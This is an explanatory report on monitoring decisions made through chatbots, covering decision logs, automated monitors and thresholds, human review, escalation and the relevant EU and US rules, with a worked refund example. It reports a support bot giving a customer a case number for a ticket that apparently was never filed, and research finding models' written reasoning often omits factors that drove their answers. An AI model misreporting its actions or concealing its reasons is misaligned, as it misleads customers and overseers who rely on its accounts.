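# Monitoring Decisions Made Through Chatbots: Logging, Human Review and Escalation

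## What chatbots decide and how monitoring works

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language, in writing or by voice. Older chatbots match keywords to stored replies. Newer ones use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to write a new answer each time. Banks, shops, clinics and town halls now use chatbots to serve customers who used to deal with a clerk. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) estimated in *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023) that about 37% of the US population had interacted with a bank's chatbot in 2022. Much of the industry still used simple rule-based chatbots at the time. In 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, which advises businesses on AI agents (chatbots that can also operate other software) that process refunds themselves.

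A chatbot-mediated decision is any decision affecting a person that a chatbot makes, states, shapes or blocks in conversation. Monitoring means recording these decisions, having software and people check them, and passing the doubtful ones to somebody who can act. The provider develops the model or chatbot, and the deployer, such as an energy supplier, offers it to its own customers. A provider may not know how its model is used unless the deployer monitors that use and reports back. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe this gap and many others in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that draws on three workshops and 87 papers. Everyone they heard from wanted monitoring after release, but few had methods that had been tested, or even a common vocabulary for it.

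### Four kinds of decision

Some chatbots can take actions, such as renewing a prescription when a patient asks for another month of blood-pressure tablets, which pilots in Utah now permit. A pharmacy holds a record of the renewal, so an investigator can start from that record.

A chatbot can also tell customers what they are entitled to, such as whether a refund is due. A customer may book, cancel or give up because of the answer, even though no money has moved. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares.

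A chatbot's control over access to staff is less visible. A customer with a wrong bill asks for a member of staff, and the chatbot asks again what the question is about. No employee has refused the customer anything, but the bill is still wrong. The CFPB's report calls these exchanges "doom loops". For *Chatbots helpen klanten vaak niet verder*, published in August 2026, the Dutch consumer association Consumentenbond asked more than 10,000 panel members about their experiences. It found that 71.2% reported getting no answer or help from the chatbot, while 10.3% reported that they did. These figures rely on memory, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The association also checked 100 companies directly, and at 34 of them customers could not see beforehand that the chatbot offered a way to reach staff.

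Chatbots also influence decisions by giving advice, as when a parent asks whether a child's fever can wait until morning and decides after reading the answer. Part of this influence comes from what the chatbot leaves out. Helming and Marsh, in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, guidelines from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, give the example of an official who asks for the best way to reduce city traffic. A chatbot could defensibly recommend congestion charges, if "best" means most efficient, or more public transport, if it means fairest. The official may never notice that a choice was made. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy regulator for its own institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that even a decision signed off by a person is in effect automated if that person accepts the output mainly because a machine produced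 it.

Several of these kinds can occur in one conversation. Within a minute, a shop's chatbot can misstate a right by misquoting the returns policy, act by turning down the claim, and block access by offering no route to staff.

### Personal and social harm

Most chatbot errors are trivial. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggest that a chatbot that helps people find a form needs only periodic oversight, while one that approves reimbursements may need a person involved in each decision. Statutes define a "significant" effect differently. In everyday terms, the serious personal harms are to health, money, legal rights and liberty.

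The EDPS's health example is the symptom checker that the company Babylon ran within a British National Health Service practice. In 2018 the care regulator reported that it had failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks. In a financial case, one person complained to the CFPB that a card payment was due that day, that the virtual assistant "kept sending me in circles", and that a late fee would follow. The Dutch competition authority (ACM) and data protection authority (AP) warn in a draft guideline, which Nieuws.nl reported on 30 November 2026, that people in debt can see their problems pile up if they get no clear answer about a bill or a benefit. Legal rights can lapse unnoticed because a chatbot may fail to recognise that a customer is invoking them, as the CFPB noted in 2023. The EDPS's example for liberty is a scoring tool rather than a chatbot. Police in Durham, England,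 kept the final say over custody but in practice frequently followed the tool's estimate of who would reoffend.

Social harm becomes visible when one looks beyond a single case. A chatbot that misreads a returns policy misleads every customer who asks about it, while a clerk who makes the same mistake misleads only the customers at one desk. Australia's Robodebt scheme was not a chatbot either, but it shows how far a repeated error can spread. Between 2016 and 2019, it compared tax records with what welfare recipients had declared and issued debt notices based on the discrepancies. According to the EDPS, staff were responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review because targets rewarded volume. Drawing on the literature, Rao and colleagues add that harm spread over thousands of people may not be visible in any individual case.

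Errors can also affect some people more than others. The CFPB found that people with limited English have particular trouble with bots that recognise only certain phrasings, and PBS's *Customer service chatbots used by banks raises concerns for consumer watchdog* reports that older customers are also at risk of getting stuck. Errors can affect people outside the conversation too. For example, a user may tell a chatbot about a plan to hurt someone who is not in the conversation and cannot complain about it.

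### One refund request, from log to remedy

Suppose a customer wants to return a coat 40 days after buying it. The shop's terms allow 60 days, longer than the law requires, but the chatbot replies that the return period has ended. This illustrates the CMA's example of a fault, an agent that does not always take the extended returns policy into account.

Monitoring first requires a decision log, the stored record from which a person can reconstruct what happened. For the coat, the log needs to contain the customer's words, the reply, the version of the returns policy the chatbot used, and any changes in the order system. These records are often stored on different machines with different owners, and Rao and colleagues list such fragmented logging among the barriers to monitoring. Consumentenbond's *Echte medewerker moeilijker te bereiken door chatbot* (2026) reports that customers could not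 save the conversation at 35 of the 100 companies checked, so only the company had evidence of any promise it made.

The next stage is an automated monitor, which is software, often another language model, that scores conversations or actions for risk. The deployer sets a threshold, and cases that score above it go to a person. A miss is a harmful case that gets through. The coat refusal is a likely miss because it is polite, fluent and consistent with a real policy, and a monitor that hasn't been given the 60-day term has no basis for flagging it. A false alarm is a harmless case that the monitor flags, such as a customer swearing at a correct refusal. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but produces more false alarms, which somebody has to read. A threshold can also be a written rule. If the shop sends every refund above £200 to a person, that rule won't send the £90 coat for review.

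Setting the threshold well requires knowing which decisions were wrong, and that knowledge often comes late or never. In the coat example, it comes only if the customer complains. Some subjects also draw far more flags than others. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of participants' chatbot conversations, physical-health chats made up under 6% of the sample, yet the detector flagged 68.8% of their turns, compared with 30.0% for legal advice. A flag is a warning, not proof of harm, but a deployer that uses one threshold for all subjects could fill its reviewers' day with flags from a single subject. Passing one check also doesn't guarantee passing another. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a version of an assistant that passed checks on correctness but then failed a separate risk test, which stopped its wider release.

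Human review should catch the errors that software misses. The CMA wants someone with appropriate experience to read exchanges regularly and to check in particular whether the agent got time limits and amounts right. A reviewer who knows the 60-day term would spot the mistake about the coat in seconds, but only if that exchange is among those they read. A shop that reads only flagged exchanges will never learn what its monitor misses. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) is about software that writes programs, but its advice to sample unflagged cases as well as flagged ones applies directly here.

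Some reviewers fail because they have too many cases or show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Others lack the standing to disagree. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into categories. Advisers had the formal power to overrule it, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little training, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Dinstein and Kim suggest giving refund cases to experienced service staff with authority to intervene, but many deployers may not have recorded who those staff are.

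Escalation passes the case to a person or body with authority to act. It can start with a reviewer, the chatbot or a customer's request. According to the EDPS, it is a false assumption that automated systems will hand over unusual cases unprompted; without an explicit mechanism for doing so, a system may carry on even when its own uncertainty is high. A chatbot may also report a handover that never happened. KIRO 7's *A customer service bot said it filed this man's help ticket* describes a Facebook user who pressed the support bot for a human and received a case number. The bot later told him that the number was fake and no ticket existed. That reply was also generated text, so it proves little by itself. A log of actions, kept separate from the transcript, would show whether the bot had filed a ticket.

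Even a real ticket may not reach anyone responsible for resolving it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends naming the person or role that owns each consequential decision, because without an owner no one is accountable for the outcome of an escalation. Under the Dutch draft guideline, as Welingelichte Kringen's *Vastgelopen in de chatbot?* summarises it, a chatbot should transfer customers to a person after a few failed attempts, and questions about illness, debt, death or divorce should go to a person at once.

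The last step is remedy, in which the customer gets the refund and the shop corrects the chatbot. The CMA asks for this to happen quickly, especially when an agent deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable people. Rao and colleagues heard from practitioners who did not know what the plan was after a monitor had found an anomaly. Correcting the prompt helps only future customers. Customers the chatbot has already turned away will hear nothing unless somebody finds them in the log, so remedy also depends on the quality of the log.

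### Before, after and in bulk

A person can review the decision about the coat at different times. In prior review, the refusal takes effect only after someone approves it. The EDPS considers oversight at this point the most consequential because a reviewer can still prevent the harm. Prior review is also slow, and a shop that reviewed every reply in advance would gain little from using a chatbot.

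Retrospective review happens after the decision has taken effect. It suits refunds, which a shop can still pay a month late, much better than prescriptions, because the patient may already have taken the tablets.

Supervising aggregate figures means tracking rates, such as refusals per week, transfers to staff and complaints, without reading any conversations. The shop might discover this way that its chatbot refuses nearly every return between day 31 and day 60, a pattern no single transcript would reveal. But the choice of figures matters a great deal. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports on a customer-support agent in live use. In the weeks after launch, response times stayed within target, customer satisfaction held steady and the company recorded no operational incidents. Over the same period, experts who read the exchanges found errors in 1,644 of 13,615 reviewed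 consultations (12.07%). A manager with only the dashboard would have seen no sign of these errors. Experts had found errors in 9.3% of the agent's interactions in the earlier trial, but the rise may reflect a different mix of customers or of reviewed cases rather than a worse agent.

### Why conversation is harder to monitor than a form

A paper or web form for returns has boxes for the date and the amount, and a web form also has a "submit" button. A program can compare the date with the policy, and the shop owes the customer an answer once they click the button.

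A customer talking to a chatbot may write "I've had it since early spring and it never fitted", which contains a request and a date but states neither clearly. This problem appeared early in banking, where the CFPB observed that chatbots might recognize a dispute only if the customer used specific words or syntax, so they could miss one phrased differently. Language models handle loose phrasing far better, but a monitor still has to infer what a form would have asked. Language models can also give a different reply when asked the same question again, so a reviewer cannot reliably recreate an exchange by retyping the question.

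Meaning also builds up over many turns. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) ran 810 simulated conversations between chatbots and users with mental-health problems, and scores for concerning behaviour rose as the conversations went on. Some scores climbed gradually, some jumped after the first turn and stayed high, and others rose and then fell again. Because the users were simulated, the study cannot show how often this happens to real people. It suggests that a monitor that scores each message separately will miss harm that is only apparent across several messages.

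Decisions are hardest to monitor when the chat may not contain one. Suppose a customer wants to return a coat, and the chatbot doesn't refuse but says that returns are "usually" possible within 30 days. The customer gives up and closes the window. The shop keeps the money, and its log shows a short, courteous chat with no refund request. When a chatbot gives advice, the user makes the decision elsewhere, such as at home or in a doctor's waiting room, where no deployer keeps a log.

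### The evidence on monitoring

Different kinds of evidence about this chain address different questions. Laws and company policies set out what a provider or deployer must do or has promised to do, but not whether it does so. Technical work on records shows what an investigator could reconstruct from them. Theory can show where a threshold should lie if its assumptions hold, and tests of automated monitors measure misses and false alarms on cases where the testers already know the right answer. Experiments on reviewers isolate automation bias, but the participants usually have nothing at stake. Field pilots are more realistic, but they are small and few. Providers have by far the most data on crises and threats of violence, and they choose what to publish. Case reports and complaints prove that a failure can happen, but not how often. Surveys and usage data come closest to showing how monitoring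 burdens the people subject to it, such as a customer who has to wait for a reviewer before returning a coat.

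## What laws and provider policies require

No single law governs how companies monitor their chatbots. European data protection law restricts decisions made without real human involvement, and the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of certain systems. In the United States, several states now regulate companion chatbots, and California and New York City have begun to address customer service. A chatbot can fall under several of these rules at once, though few apply to the one that refused to take back the coat.

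### When the output is the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The examples in the regulation's preamble are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

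A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union made it much harder for a company to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by paying an employee to sign whatever the machine produces. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its business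 partners made the decisions.

The court disagreed and held that the score was itself a decision. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. It was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ an explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculates a score. The court added that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. This matters for chatbots, whose users may not realise that there was a decision to object to.

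Suppose a software company runs a chatbot that interviews loan applicants for a bank. The chatbot asks about income and debts, then sends the bank a rating, and a bank employee signs the letter. If the employee follows the rating in nearly every case, the facts are close to those in SCHUFA, and the rating would probably count as the decision even though a person signed. But the employee makes the decision if the chatbot only collects payslips and points out a missing page, while the employee works out from the documents what the applicant can afford.

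The ruling applies less clearly when the bank runs the chatbot itself, because the court tied its answer to the circumstances of the case, in which one company passed a score to another. Inside a single company, the dispute is more likely to be about whether the employee really takes part in the decision. The EDPS's test is whether the employee simply defers to the machine. In UK law, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making*, the test is now whether there was "meaningful human involvement".

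No single number can show whether either test is met. An employee who changes four of a chatbot's 1,000 recommendations may be approving the rest without reading them, or the chatbot may have been right the other 996 times. An investigator would have to find out what she could see, how long she spent on each case, and whether she corrected the errors she could have found.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies less clearly to the coat than to the loan. The refusal denied the customer something that the shop's own terms promised, which is arguably a legal effect. But the GDPR's preamble describes decisions that evaluate "personal aspects" of someone, and this chatbot got a time limit wrong without assessing the customer. Article 22 applies even less clearly to advice, because the user makes the final decision. If a chatbot keeps a customer from reaching staff, a court may not recognise that as a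 decision.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classes certain uses of AI as "high-risk" and sets requirements for systems in that class, including human oversight. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the wording as it stood on 27 July 2026. The provider either builds the necessary measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to put in place.

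Under Article 14, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be free to disregard or reverse an output, and able to stop the system. For a chatbot that recommends who gets unemployment benefit, this might mean telling case workers that it handles irregular income badly and giving them a way to enter a different result.

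Article 14 has no general rule that a person must approve each output. It comes close only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. For other systems, the oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. A deployer could therefore argue that reviewing a sample of outputs afterwards is enough for one system, while a regulator could insist on prior review for another.

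*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the lack of clear standards for when oversight is "effective", or when an overseer understands a system well enough. Compliance with the duty concerning automation bias is especially hard to test, because a reviewer can attend a training course and define the term correctly but still approve a wrong answer.

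*Automation bias in the AI Act* raises the related objection that the Act concentrates on providers and so does too little about the design and working conditions that cause automation bias. A better override button would have done little for the Polish job-centre advisers, who could already overrule the program but often lacked the time or their managers' support to do so.

These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The delay did not cover the whole Act, and its transparency rules have applied since August 2026.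 But nobody can yet study how deployers comply with a binding Article 14 or whether it prevents harm.

### Which chatbots are high-risk

Whether a chatbot is classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on what it is for. The high-risk list in *Annex III*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems that evaluate job applications, creditworthiness and eligibility for public benefits, price life and health insurance, sort emergency calls, or triage emergency patients.

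Small differences in purpose can decide whether a chatbot is high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, describes a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about one person's application for care benefits. The Commission considers it high-risk because its answers materially influence the outcome, even though the case handler remains responsible for the final decision. A chatbot that only tells the case handler facts such as the applicant's age is exempt from the high-risk requirements, because it performs a narrow procedural task and the case handler must check the information.

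Under the AI Act, as under the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, a human signature doesn't settle whether the law applies. But Article 22 of the GDPR concerns a decision that is in substance automated, while the AI Act can cover a system that only influences a person's decision.

The Commission considers a chatbot high-risk if it judges how severe and urgent contacts with an emergency mental health service are. It does not consider a customer-support chatbot high-risk if the chatbot helps people complete a credit application but takes no part in assessing them. This holds even if the chatbot tells applicants how particular answers could affect their chances. An applicant wrongly told that their chances are poor might give up, and the bank would then have no refusal to review.

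Software that prices a health insurance policy is high-risk under the AI Act, but the Commission places software that checks whether a health insurance claim is valid outside that category. A chatbot that rejects a claim for an operation could therefore fall outside Article 14, even though the rejection would affect the patient far more than a slightly higher premium. Article 22 of the GDPR might still protect the patient. These examples are the Commission's reading of the Act, and a court could disagree.

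Deployers also have to check whether a function they add makes a chatbot high-risk. Law firm William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, a system with a broad purpose becomes high-risk as a whole if one of its intended functions is high-risk. A bank's general assistant could become high-risk when the bank lets it assess loan applicants. The shop's returns chatbot has no high-risk function, since refunding a coat is not on the list of high-risk uses.

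### Companion chatbots and people in crisis

American states have written narrower rules, mostly for chatbots that people use for company or emotional support. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions, but excludes bots that businesses use only for customer service. Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that the definition may still cover general assistants and tutors, because it depends on what a chatbot can do, even if companionship is not its main purpose.

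SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026. An operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available, may not let it talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. The operator must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation. None of these requirements obliges an employee to read the conversation or contact the user.

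The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), or HB 2225, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and explicitly allows the response to be "automated or human-mediated". Its customer-service exemption is narrower than California's. A service bot can lose the exemption if it sustains a relationship with users and tends to provoke emotional responses. Washington also requires operators to look for signs of eating disorders. Their methods must be "reasonable", whereas California's law refers to evidence.

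Oregon's SB 1546, which takes effect on the same day, goes further. Gluck explains that the operator must use clinical expertise to determine how the chatbot will intervene further if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a referral. The law does not define this further intervention, so it could mean transferring the user to a trained person or sending a second, more insistent message from the same chatbot.

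All three states require detection, but none clearly requires escalation to a person at the company. A referral leaves the next step to the user, who may be in no condition to take it. Sending every flagged conversation to staff would also have drawbacks, including for users who spoke freely because they thought nobody was reading.

The states also require operators to publish or report how many referrals they issue. California's annual reports to its Office of Suicide Prevention begin on 1 July 2027. These figures will be easy to misread. An operator that reports 50,000 referrals may have many users in distress, a low threshold for referral, or a smaller group who triggered the notice repeatedly. Readers also can't tell from the count how many people the detector missed or whether anyone called the hotline.

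Enforcement differs between the states. In California, a person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Washington treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive act under its Consumer Protection Act. Gluck's overview lists statutory damages (a sum fixed by law) for Washington too, but Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) says the state has none and that claimants can seek actual damages, which a court may triple. The text of HB 2225 names no sum, which supports the law firm's account.

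### A right to reach a person

California's AB 1609 covers ordinary customer service, which the companion laws mostly leave out. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*. A chatbot may answer first, but when a customer asks for a person, the company must connect them within 15 minutes or book a specific call-back time within one business day.

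A company that makes a reasonable effort complies with the law even when it misses the 15-minute deadline. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so a customer stuck in a loop cannot sue under it. The law doesn't apply to hospitals or credit bureaus. Its opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, which warned that staff working against the clock would hurry one customer off the phone to get to the next. That is a reasonable worry, because a company could meet the deadline every time and still resolve fewer complaints.

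New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a stricter rule on 20 October 2026. National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems* reports that businesses would have to offer a transfer to a person in a single step, such as a button or a voice command. Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026) adds that customers would not have to justify the request. If no one is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business would have to explain another way to reach a person.

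A business that offered neither would be presumed to be acting deceptively and unconscionably unless it proved otherwise. It would also have to keep records of customer interactions for at least three years.

It is unclear which companies the rule would cover. Infobae, citing Bloomberg Law, says that it would not cover airlines and national banks, while National Law Review treats the coverage of banks as an open question. The timetable is also unclear. National Law Review gives 19 November 2026 for the public hearing, but Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) gives 18 December for both the hearing and the end of the comment period. The October text is a proposal, and the city may still change it.

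Steven Fulop, who heads the business group Partnership for New York City, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had really resolved a problem. His question matters because the proposal would also penalise businesses that advertise customer service and then "repeatedly and unreasonably" give useless or wrong answers. An inspector could test a transfer button in a minute, but judging answers requires somebody to read conversations and know the correct reply.

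According to National Law Review, the law professor Adam Levitin raised a different objection, that the person who picks up may have to follow a script or may lack the authority to fix anything. A transfer to such a person would satisfy the single-step rule without being a real escalation.

Even with better staffing, these rules would help only customers who know that something has gone wrong. The customer with the coat believes that the return period has ended, so has no reason to press the button.

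### The duties side by side

The table lists the main rules but doesn't show whether companies comply with them. Evidence on whether reviewers read cases before signing, or whether customers get refunds after reaching a person, comes from records, experiments and field data.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Trigger | What a person must be able to do | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Organisations that control personal data | Solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Intervene and consider the individual's objections, if the organisation relies on contract or consent | Orders and fines from data protection authorities |
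| AI Act Article 14, for Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 | Providers, with some measures left to deployers | High-risk use | Understand, monitor, override and stop the system | Penalties under national law |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Nothing specified; an automated referral is enough | Private lawsuits: actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
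| Washington HB 2225, from 1 January 2027 | Operators of companion chatbots | Signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including eating disorders | Nothing specified; the response may be automated | Consumer-protection claims: actual damages, which a court may triple |
| California AB 1609, from 1 January 2027 | Companies with revenue above $500 million | Customer asks for a person | Take the call within 15 minutes or call back at a booked time | Up to $5,000 for a first violation, $10,000 for each later one |
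| New York City proposal | Businesses serving the city's consumers | Use of an automated customer-service system | Take over after a single step, or be reachable by another stated route | $525 for a first violation, rising to $3,500; compensation for customers |

### Provider policies and how to detect a breach

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish usage policies that set the terms on which customers may use their models. A provider can use these terms to require human review of high-stakes decisions, even in countries where no statute requires it and before the AI Act's requirements apply. It can enforce them by withdrawing access to the model. But a person wrongly refused a loan by a chatbot is not a party to the contract between the provider and its customer, and may not know which company's model was involved.

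Human-review clauses are difficult for a provider to enforce because the review takes place outside the model. A bank might send applicants' details to a provider's model and ask for a recommendation. If the provider can see the request, an automated monitor might detect that it concerns credit, but the provider cannot see whether an employee then spends 20 minutes on the file or the bank's software forwards a refusal to the applicant within a second.

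Some patterns would justify asking whether a human reviews the decisions. For example, thousands of refusal letters overnight, each complete and addressed to a named applicant, would suggest that nobody was reading them, although the bank might be preparing drafts for staff to check the next morning. An instruction in the prompt that "a human will review this" doesn't prove that anyone does. A monitor that treated every credit conversation as a breach would raise false alarms about careful deployers and could miss a careless one that described its task in neutral terms.

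The provider could ask the bank for evidence of who reviewed each case, what information they had, when they decided and how often they changed the result. It could also reserve a right to audit in the contract and give members of the public a way to complain. These measures depend on the bank's records being detailed enough to show whether an employee reviewed the decision. A log entry showing only that an employee clicked "approve" at 10:42 would not be enough. An auditor would also need to know when the case was opened and which documents the employee looked at.

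## What a decision log must contain

A transcript of the coat conversation shows what the customer and the chatbot wrote, but not which returns policy the chatbot consulted, what purchase date the order system supplied, or what happened to the order afterwards. The chatbot could have given the same reply because it read an outdated policy, miscounted the days, or received the wrong date. Each of these faults needs a different fix and affects different customers.

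### The steps between question and answer

A decision log has to identify the chatbot that was running, including the versions of its model and its prompt (the deployer's standing instructions). Either may change between a conversation and a complaint about it. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes software for finding gaps in AI Act compliance, treats a log with no link to the system version as a defect.

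Many service chatbots retrieve company documents before they answer. The log should keep the retrieved passage or a version number that leads to it, because a link to the returns policy will open the current version, not necessarily the one the chatbot used. Records that a chatbot looks up through tool calls (requests to other software), such as a customer's order, may also change before anyone investigates. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) therefore proposes storing what each tool returned and when. It also proposes numbering every step and recording which earlier output that step used. Otherwise, an investigator might know that the chatbot opened two policies but not which one led it to refuse a request.

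The log needs separate fields for the rule applied, the monitor's score, the monitor's version and the threshold in force that day. The shop must record these for conversations the monitor passed as well as those it flagged. Otherwise it will have no record of the conversation about the coat, which the monitor passed.

For human review, *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites a security standard from the software-security organisation OWASP that calls for recording the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* also calls for the reviewer's authority, what triggered the intervention and the escalation route. The log should also include the reviewer's reasons and, as with the bank's loan approvals, the documents they opened.

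Even the user's name can be hard to record. The company in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) set up a logging system in about 32 person-hours, but it recorded which organisation was using the AI, not which individual. Identifying individuals would have required changing the login system and might have conflicted with data privacy.

The log should also record the action taken, separately from the chatbot's reply, and the notice given to the user, including any reasons and any way to object. Staff should add later corrections as new entries, because overwriting the original would destroy the evidence of the mistake.

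Some important events in a conversation don't fit any of these fields. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* proposes also recording who had authority at each point, who was responsible for the final decision, and any attempts to clear up a misunderstanding. If the customer had replied "but your website says 60 days" and the chatbot had repeated its answer, that exchange would belong in the log.

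A message may also start a legal process. Mondaq gives the example of US Regulation E, under which a bank must follow set procedures after a customer gives proper notice of an error in an electronic transfer. If a customer types "that transfer was not mine" to a chatbot, whether this counts as notice depends partly on the channel and the bank's own procedures. The log should therefore show when the message arrived, through which channel, and whether it reached the team that handles disputes.

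*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when several chatbots or companies share a task, no single log captures the whole decision. A shared case number at least lets an investigator combine the separate logs, provided that every company kept its own.

### The record of a wrongly refused refund

Suppose the coat's owner sees the 60-day term on the shop's website on 22 June and complains. The invented record below includes the review that followed.

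| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and time | Case 7714, website chat, 10 June 2026, 14:02 |
| Request | "I'd like to return this coat, it doesn't fit"; order 5521 |
| Chatbot version | Model release of 12 May; shop prompt, version 18 |
| Document retrieved | Returns policy, version 3 (30 days) |
| Tool call and result | Order lookup, 14:02: bought 1 May, £90, no return so far |
| Rule applied | 30-day limit; 40 days elapsed; refuse |
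| Monitor | Version 6; score 0.08; threshold 0.70; no flag |
| Prior review | None |
| Action | Return request closed as refused, 14:03 |
| Notice to customer | "The return period has ended"; no route to staff offered |
| Retrospective review | 24 June, R. Osei, returns specialist with authority to pay refunds. Opened the order and policy version 4. Reason: version 4 (60 days) replaced version 3 on 1 April |
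| Correction | 25 June: £90 refunded, customer told, version 3 removed from the chatbot's search index |

Osei checks the dates first. The coat was 40 days old on 10 June, so the order system and the arithmetic were both right, but the chatbot had received the wrong version of the policy. The shop had added version 4 to the chatbot's search index on 1 April without removing version 3, so the search could return either. Telling the chatbot to read the policy more carefully would not have helped, because it had followed the page it received.

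Osei can test this explanation by running the request several times with version 4 instead of version 3. If the chatbot now accepts the return every time, the old page is very probably the cause. If it still sometimes refuses, Osei has a second fault to look for.

Osei uses the same field to find the other customers, searching for every conversation since 1 April in which the chatbot retrieved version 3. There are 412. In 260 of them, the order was less than 31 or more than 60 days old, so both versions gave the same answer that day. In another 110, the order was between 31 and 60 days old. The remaining 42 customers never gave an order number, and the shop may have no way to contact them.

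The log records refusals for 83 of the 110 customers. The other 27 read that returns were "usually" possible within 30 days and left without making a request, so a search for refused returns would have missed them. Even the wider search can't identify every affected customer. A customer who asked on day 20, read that the limit was 30 days and gave up on day 35 would be among the 260, but nothing in the log would show that they still wanted to return anything.

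### Why the chatbot's explanation is not proof

To fill in the "rule applied" field, the shop's software can record the limit and the number of days it compared, or the shop can ask the language model why it refused and store the answer. That answer may be the actual reason for the refusal or only a plausible one.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far a model's written reasoning can be trusted. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Those models date from early 2025, and the rates may be quite different for current ones. But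 if a model's stated reasons omit a factor, an investigator still can't conclude that the factor played no part.

Changing one step and rerunning the rest, as Osei does, gives better evidence but can also mislead. Mahale built a small artificial decision process in which one step retrieved information, a later step usually acted on it, and two other steps had no effect. An established method, which selects the last step that still made a detectable difference, picked the acting step in all 60 runs. Mahale's method selects the step whose own choice changed the outcome most, and it picked the retrieval step in 52 of the 60 runs.

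Both answers are defensible, so an investigator has to say which question they are answering. For the coat, the first method would probably point to the command that closed the request, and the second to the outdated policy. Mahale also found that in about one run in ten the retrieval appeared to have exactly zero effect, because its direct and indirect effects cancelled out. One rerun that changes nothing therefore doesn't rule out a step as a cause. These results come from a toy process, and Mahale had no live system to test them on.

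### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems that can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by both provider and deployer. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, and not for a chatbot that assesses loan applicants. The biometric logs must record at least the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

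Technical standards could fill the gap, but Mahale reports that the Commission simply asked for a logging standard with specifications covering everything in Article 12. A draft standard was out for consultation until August 2026 and may be more specific.

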